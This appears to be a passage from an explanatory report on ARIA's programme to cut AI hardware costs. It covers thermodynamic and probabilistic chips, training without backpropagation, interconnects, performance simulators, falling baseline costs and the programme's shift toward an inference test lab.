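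Donatella and colleagues also tested how much precision K-FAC needs. K-FAC was competitive with a standard full-precision method on an image task when the results of the inversion were 8-bit. Eight bits divide a range into steps of about 0.4% of its width, somewhat finer than ARIA's 1% target.

The time advantage depends on the matrix too. Digital inversion takes time proportional to n³ for a layer n numbers wide, while the upper bound for the thermodynamic method is proportional to n²κ², where κ is the ratio between the stiffest and softest directions. Ignoring other constants, the bound is lower than the digital time at n = 1,000 only if κ is below about 32. Donatella and colleagues have some evidence that typical cases take less time than the bound.

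Signaloid is taking a different approach to inversion for ARIA, using a chip that calculates with probability distributions. The company has finished the design and planned to deliver its first engineering samples in the third quarter of 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Signaloid unveils new AI accelerator ASIC*. ARIA is to receive systems based on the chip for second-order training.

### Using noise for random sampling

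Many algorithms, such as Monte Carlo sampling, need random numbers. Diffusion models also need them, because they produce an image by starting with random static and gradually removing the noise. A digital computer has to calculate its random numbers, even though every physical device already contains noise.

The natural noise around Normal's circuit board was too weak to affect it, so its designers added noise from a random-number generator. Generating this noise used energy, which is one reason the board did not demonstrate an energy saving, according to Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow*.

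Even if the noise is free to generate, it still has to reach the hardware that uses it. Bramhavar told IEEE Spectrum that the interface between the hardware that creates the noise and the hardware that does the computing could cancel out all the gains. He called this the big technological obstacle.

Normal Computing's ARIA project is called Thermodynamic Matrix Inversion, but the company's first chip, CN101, targets diffusion models and inference. Normal produced the chip in June 2025, and it output data in its first test that August. The company has announced a goal of up to 1,000 times better energy efficiency on selected tasks. In March 2026, ARIA still described that figure as a target and said it was unclear how far the approach could scale.

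Unlike the earlier board, CN101 also uses digital processing. Quanta Magazine reported that other experts had not yet assessed the chip. Normal lists lattice random walks among the uses of its chips. These simulate random motion with small fixed steps, such as one up or down, so the hardware does not need to produce precise random numbers. *Lattice Random Walk Discretisations of Stochastic Differential Equations* (2025) suggests that special hardware could make such simulations many orders of magnitude faster, but leaves building it to future work.

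Extropic, a start-up outside the ARIA programme, makes chips whose bits flip at random, with probabilities that depend on their neighbours. In September 2026, Extropic's *Z1T* put their energy efficiency at more than 100 times that of GPUs for models that resemble transformers, the networks behind today's language models. The models average many random outputs to get ordinary numbers, which takes time. Estimating the probability that a fair random bit is 1 to within one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent readings. Extropic also plans to split the work between its chips and conventional processors, so it faces the interface problem that Bramhavar described.

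Marian Verhelst at KU Leuven leads an ARIA project on Ising machines, which are networks of two-state elements that influence one another and settle into low-energy combinations. The design uses analogue circuits locally and digital circuits to connect them, which should limit how far analogue errors spread.

### Training without backpropagation

Nearly all AI training uses backpropagation, which starts from the error in a network's output and works backwards, layer by layer, to find how each weight should change. It suits GPUs, but an analogue machine would need to store each layer's results and send precise errors back through the network.

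Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, lets a physical network find the changes by settling twice:

1. Apply the input and let the network settle. Its output is the prediction.
2. Nudge the output slightly towards the right answer and let the network settle again.
3. Change each weight according to the difference between the two states at that point.

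In a network of resistors, the update to each resistor depends only on the voltage across it in the two states. If the nudge lowers that voltage, the resistor's conductance should rise. Because the real circuit produces both states, the method can also compensate for some manufacturing flaws.

If the nudge is small, noise can hide the difference between the two states, but a larger nudge normally makes the updates less accurate. In 2022 Axel Laborieux and Friedemann Zenke, whose work ARIA's call cites, found a way to keep the updates accurate with larger nudges. In simulations, their method matched backpropagation on photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels.

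Language models are a much harder test because a network with one resistor per weight would need 175 billion adjustable resistors to hold GPT-3, and developers could not easily rearrange them for a new design. Bramhavar had already conceded that such methods were unproven at scale, and in 2024 he told IEEE Spectrum that none of the alternatives worked as well as backpropagation.

ARIA chose three projects in this area. At Rain AI, a chip start-up, Scellier leads a project to scale such algorithms to the size of modern networks, and Jack Kendall leads one on computing with connected resistors. Bipin Rajendran's team at King's College London combines random electrical spikes with learning methods that avoid backpropagation.

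Bramhavar thinks backpropagation's lead may be partly due to the hardware. Researchers develop algorithms that run well on the chips they have, and engineers design chips for the algorithms already in use. If he is right, a fair test of the alternatives needs new algorithms and new hardware together, which makes the test more expensive and a failure harder to interpret.

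## Would the savings survive in a complete system, and against cheaper ordinary hardware?

A saving in one device can shrink or vanish once the device depends on memory, networks, power and cooling. ARIA funds connections and simulators to address this. The saving also shrinks as ordinary chips get cheaper, so ARIA funds regular benchmarking to keep track of the difference. But its largest test site is for inference, so it will not test the original claim about training.

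### Why ARIA counts the whole system

In September 2026, ARIA wrote that an improvement in one component "may disappear, or become much more valuable" across a whole rack, a cabinet of connected computers.

Power alone can make a large difference to speed. KRAI, a British benchmarking company, ran one MLPerf test on the UK supercomputer Isambard-AI and on a cluster of Nvidia H200s, using the same number of GPUs from the same generation. The test took 30–35% longer on Isambard-AI, where each chip drew about 510 watts, compared with 700 on the H200 cluster. KRAI thinks the lower power largely explains the slower run, according to MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0*. The two machines used almost the same energy for the job, so they would score about the same on operations per watt, even though the H200s did about a third more work per hour.

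Bramhavar asked ARIA's teams whether to replace the cost target with a hardware measure such as operations per watt. In February 2025 the teams argued for keeping it, because they thought that hardware specifications always miss something and that full cost matters most in whether people adopt a technology. Electricity is only a few percent of the cost of developing a leading model. If it were 6%, a chip with the same price and speed that used a thousandth of the power would reduce the total cost by just under 6%.

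### Connecting the chips

ARIA asked for connections that link the most chips at the highest bandwidth and the lowest cost. It counts the lowest bandwidth between any two points in the network, because chips that share a training step often have to wait for the slowest exchange.

These aims conflict. Connecting every pair of chips directly would take about 131,000 links for 512 chips and about 50 million for 10,000. Engineers use switches instead, which add cost, power use and delay.

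Larger clusters already lose some efficiency. CoreWeave trained DeepSeek-V3 to the same quality on three sizes of cluster, all with Nvidia's GB300 chips:

| GPUs | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 5.54 | 189 |
| 4,096 | 3.09 | 211 |
| 8,192 | 2.02 | 276 |

CoreWeave calls this near-linear scaling, but the fastest run used 46% more GPU time than the slowest. Communication probably explains part of the increase. Larger clusters also tend to process more examples at a time, which can raise total computation.

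ARIA funds two projects in this area. Alphawave Semi, which designs high-speed connections, wants to link tens of thousands of accelerators over up to 150 metres. According to ARIA, Alphawave's circuits convert between electrical signals and light, and should carry more than 10 terabits a second per millimetre of chip edge. At that density, less than 3 millimetres of edge would match the speed of an H100's memory. A chip could read another chip's memory at about the same rate as its own, although 150 metres of fibre would delay each message by about 0.75 microseconds.

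Noa Zilberman leads 16 researchers at Oxford who are redesigning the connections, from the optics to the network. They aim to make them resilient and manufacturable as well as fast (University of Oxford, 2024).

Better connections can save only the time that chips now spend waiting for them. R&D World, citing data from Meta, reports that chips wait for roughly two-fifths of the time. Removing all that waiting would make a system at most 1.7 times as fast. The rest of a thousandfold saving would have to come from cheaper connections, cheaper chips or designs that current networks make impossible.

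### Simulating machines that do not exist

No team can afford to build a full-scale system around an unproven device, so ARIA pays two groups to write software that estimates how such a system would perform. One is imec, a Belgian chip research centre with a laboratory in Cambridge. It received £3 million, according to EEJournal.

Svedas, Laubeuf and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Architecture Performance Modeling of Distributed ML Workloads Using StableHLO*, describe imec's method. The user supplies a program for one complete training step, the speeds of the chips and their memory, and the layout of the network. The software then works in three stages:

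1. It separates the calculations from the exchanges of data between chips.
2. It estimates how long each calculation takes. The quickest method divides the number of operations by the chip's peak speed, divides the number of bytes by the memory's peak speed, and takes the longer of the two times. Another method runs each piece of the program on a real chip.
3. It passes these times to a network simulator, which adds the exchanges and finds the time for the whole step.

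Svedas and colleagues compared the estimates with real Nvidia machines. The table shows how far each method was from the measured time.

| Training test | Estimate from peak speeds | Pieces timed on real chips |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama 3 models on 4 GPUs | about 35% | 25–40% |
| Llama 2 7B on 16 GPUs | 39% | 29% |
| Llama 2 7B on 128 GPUs | 26% | 54% |

The peak-speed method was always too optimistic, because real chips rarely reach their peak speed. Timing the pieces separately was too pessimistic, because the software that prepares a program for a chip can optimise the pieces better together than in isolation.

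Accurate simulation of one component did not guarantee accurate simulation of the whole system. For Google's TPU chips, one detailed simulator was off by about 18% on large matrix multiplications but by 27–38% on full training steps. The simple peak-speed method was off by only 19–24%. Detailed simulation of GPUs was impractical. In a test with a model of only about four million weights, 20 of 42 pieces of GPU code ran successfully, and the median piece took more than two hours.

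The software was much better at predicting how much faster one generation of Nvidia chips would be than the last. The average error was 4.3% when it timed pieces on real chips and 12% when it used peak speeds. This is encouraging because ARIA's target is also a ratio. But some errors cancel out between successive Nvidia chips because they have similar designs and run similar software. Fewer would probably cancel in a comparison between a GPU and a grid of resistors, which differ far more.

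Nobody can time pieces of a program on a chip that does not exist yet, so predictions must come from detailed simulators or the optimistic peak-speed method. Both depend on figures from the device's designers. An error of 39% would matter little by itself, because if a run took 1.6 times as long as predicted, a predicted thousandfold saving would still be about 600-fold. A wrong assumption about signal converters or manufacturing costs could reduce the saving much more.

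imec also has a separate tool, imec.kelis, which it says comes within 12% of the real result for large language models on A100 and H100 systems. Simulators can therefore be fairly accurate for familiar chips.

The other ARIA group, from Imperial College London, Cambridge and Edinburgh, runs a project called AIxSIM, which aims to estimate how new hardware affects a model's accuracy as well as the system's speed and power use. Accuracy matters for analogue devices because a fast and cheap machine is useless if its errors stop the model from learning.

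### How fast is the baseline moving?

ARIA's £4.4 million baseline relies on a GPT-3 test that MLPerf has since dropped, so newer results do not directly show how much faster the same job has become.

| Year | Model | System | Minutes | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 512 H100s | 58.3 | about 500 |
| 2026 | Llama 3.1, 405 billion weights | 4,096 GB300s | 9.77 | about 670 |
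| 2026 | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 2,048 GB300s | 5.54 | about 190 |

The tests differ in their models, data and quality targets. DeepSeek-V3 has the most weights but took the fewest GPU-hours, partly because it uses only some of its weights for each token.

Tests that stayed in the suite allow a fairer comparison. AMD's 2026 chips fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an older language model, 3.5 times as fast as the chips AMD entered in 2025. Nvidia reports that its GB300 systems were up to 1.6 times as fast as the previous GB200 systems at the same scale. Neither figure accounts for price.

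AMD also switched from 8-bit to 4-bit number formats between its two entries, so digital chips already exploit the tolerance of imprecise numbers that analogue hardware relies on.

#### Computing per pound

ARIA's 2024 call said that the long exponential fall in the cost of computing had ended. According to Epoch AI's figures, a pound still buys about 33% more computing each year, so the fall seems to have slowed rather than ended.

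If computing per pound grows by a fraction g each year, a thousandfold improvement takes ln(1000) / ln(1 + g) years:

| Growth in computing per pound | Time to double | Time to improve a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 33% a year | 2.4 years | 24 years |
| 40% a year | 2.1 years | 21 years |
| 59% a year | 1.5 years | 15 years |

Growth could slow down further, especially if memory stays scarce.

Bramhavar expects the programme's main effects over about a decade. If the computing that a dollar buys grows by 33% a year, ordinary hardware would become about 17 times cheaper in that time. A new machine that met ARIA's target a decade after the baseline would then still be about 58 times cheaper than ordinary hardware, but not 1,000 times. To be 1,000 times cheaper, it would have to cost about one 17,000th as much as the baseline system.

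#### Better algorithms

Algorithms are improving faster than hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the computation. At that rate, a thousandfold saving would take less than four years without any new hardware.

Gains in algorithms and hardware multiply if the new hardware can run the new algorithms. A method that needs a sixth of the computation, run on a machine with a thousandth of the cost per operation, would cut the cost by a factor of 6,000. ARIA's programme does not fund algorithms whose main benefits are available on chips already on sale. Bramhavar wants the new hardware either to add to the gains from such algorithms or to make new kinds of algorithm possible.

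But a new algorithm can also make a device less useful. Bramhavar pointed to two recent changes when he reviewed the programme in February 2025. OpenAI had released reasoning models, which improve their answers by doing more inference, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had published efficient ways to train a model much larger than GPT-3. He thought many news reports had misrepresented the size of DeepSeek's savings but regarded its methods as a real advance.

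A device that made only arithmetic cheaper would help DeepSeek-V3's expert layers much less than ordinary layers. Suppose a batch of 4,096 tokens passes through 256 experts and each token uses eight of them. Each expert then receives 128 tokens on average. With two-byte weights, the chip can do about 128 operations for each byte of weights it fetches, but an H100 needs about 295 to keep its arithmetic units busy, so fetching weights is the limit. In an ordinary layer, all 4,096 tokens would use the same weights, and arithmetic would be the limit. Larger batches reduce the problem, but the chips still have to send each token to the right experts.

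### From training to inference

ARIA at first left inference to companies. In 2025 Bramhavar concluded that repeated inference had become another way to improve models, alongside pre-training (the main training run) and fine-tuning (later training for particular uses). He thought it would be hard to predict which of the three would matter most.

The programme's largest investment now goes to the Scaling Inference Lab, a test site run by the non-profit company CommonAI. ARIA has committed £50 million, and the government promised at least £20 million more in DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026). Every six months, the lab plans to build a new rack containing one unproven technology and compare the rack with commercial systems on real workloads.

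Inference chips already attract plenty of money. DSIT alone plans to spend £400 million on specialised chips for a new supercomputer, including £150 million on novel inference chips. ARIA justifies the lab by arguing that start-ups have nowhere to test their technology in a full system, because a few companies sell large, closed systems. Bramhavar also thinks that low-power chips, new networks and open interfaces can cut costs faster than the industry's focus on peak performance.

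#### The first racks

The lab's first three clusters mostly rearrange existing kinds of chip:

- **Cluster 1** uses cheap and older GPUs, each of which handles some of the model's layers. For a layer 10,000 numbers wide, a chip passes on only about 20 kilobytes per token, so slow connections may be enough. But each token still has to go through every chip in turn, and the cluster needs many simultaneous requests to keep all the chips busy.
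- **Cluster 2**, with the start-up Callosum, combines different types of accelerator and gives each the work that suits it. Reading a long prompt needs a lot of arithmetic, for example, while writing the answer needs fast memory.
- **Cluster 3**, with Oriole Networks, tests switches that send light directly between chips and can change its path within nanoseconds.

By November 2026, ARIA's *The Scaling Inference Lab* listed a fourth cluster, which uses optical processors from the company Lumai. ARIA had not funded any optical computing projects in its first round in 2024. Lumai's technology is meant to cut data-centre power by 90% and process data 50 times as fast. ARIA's September and November accounts give no measured results for any of the clusters.

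Ordinary hardware is improving quickly too. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* benchmark replays real coding sessions by AI agents, including their pauses and long documents. According to Forkast, a system with Nvidia's Blackwell chips supported roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as one with the older H200 chips. This is a measure of power efficiency, not cost, but a start-up that compared its chip with an H200 would greatly overstate its advantage.

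#### TEAS

ARIA has also funded TEAS, an inference benchmark developed by researchers at Edinburgh, its supercomputing centre EPCC and Imperial College London. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) announced it in September. The benchmark measures the cost and speed of whole systems, including the time agents spend waiting for other software, and estimates the cost of both renting and buying the hardware. It covers chips from Nvidia and AMD as well as newer designs from Tenstorrent and Cerebras. The researchers found no overall winner, since the cheapest chip is rarely the fastest. They plan to add measured energy use and run more samples of each setup.

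TEAS closely matches part of what ARIA requested in its February 2025 benchmarking call. ARIA also asked for cost estimates for pre-training and fine-tuning, which TEAS does not provide. EPCC credits the Scaling Compute programme but does not mention the call, so a link between TEAS and the call is plausible but unconfirmed.

Edinburgh and Imperial are also part of one of the simulator teams. In 2024, ARIA said teams with other awards from the programme could not be its independent testers. If TEAS did come from the benchmarking call, ARIA must have relaxed that rule or relied on separation between groups at the same universities.

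#### A different goal

In its 2024 call, ARIA aimed to cut the hardware cost of *training* large models. In September 2026, it described the same target as a cut in the cost of *running* large-scale AI. Its current programme page mentions only the cost of AI hardware, while its page of past funding calls still refers to training.

Inference is easier than training for unconventional hardware because the weights stay fixed, errors don't have to be sent back through the network, and low precision does less harm. A rack that made inference a thousand times cheaper would be a major achievement, but it would not show that the same hardware could train a model. Fractile's analogue multiplier, for example, is intended for inference, and ARIA says it is an open question whether the device could ever be precise enough for large-scale training.
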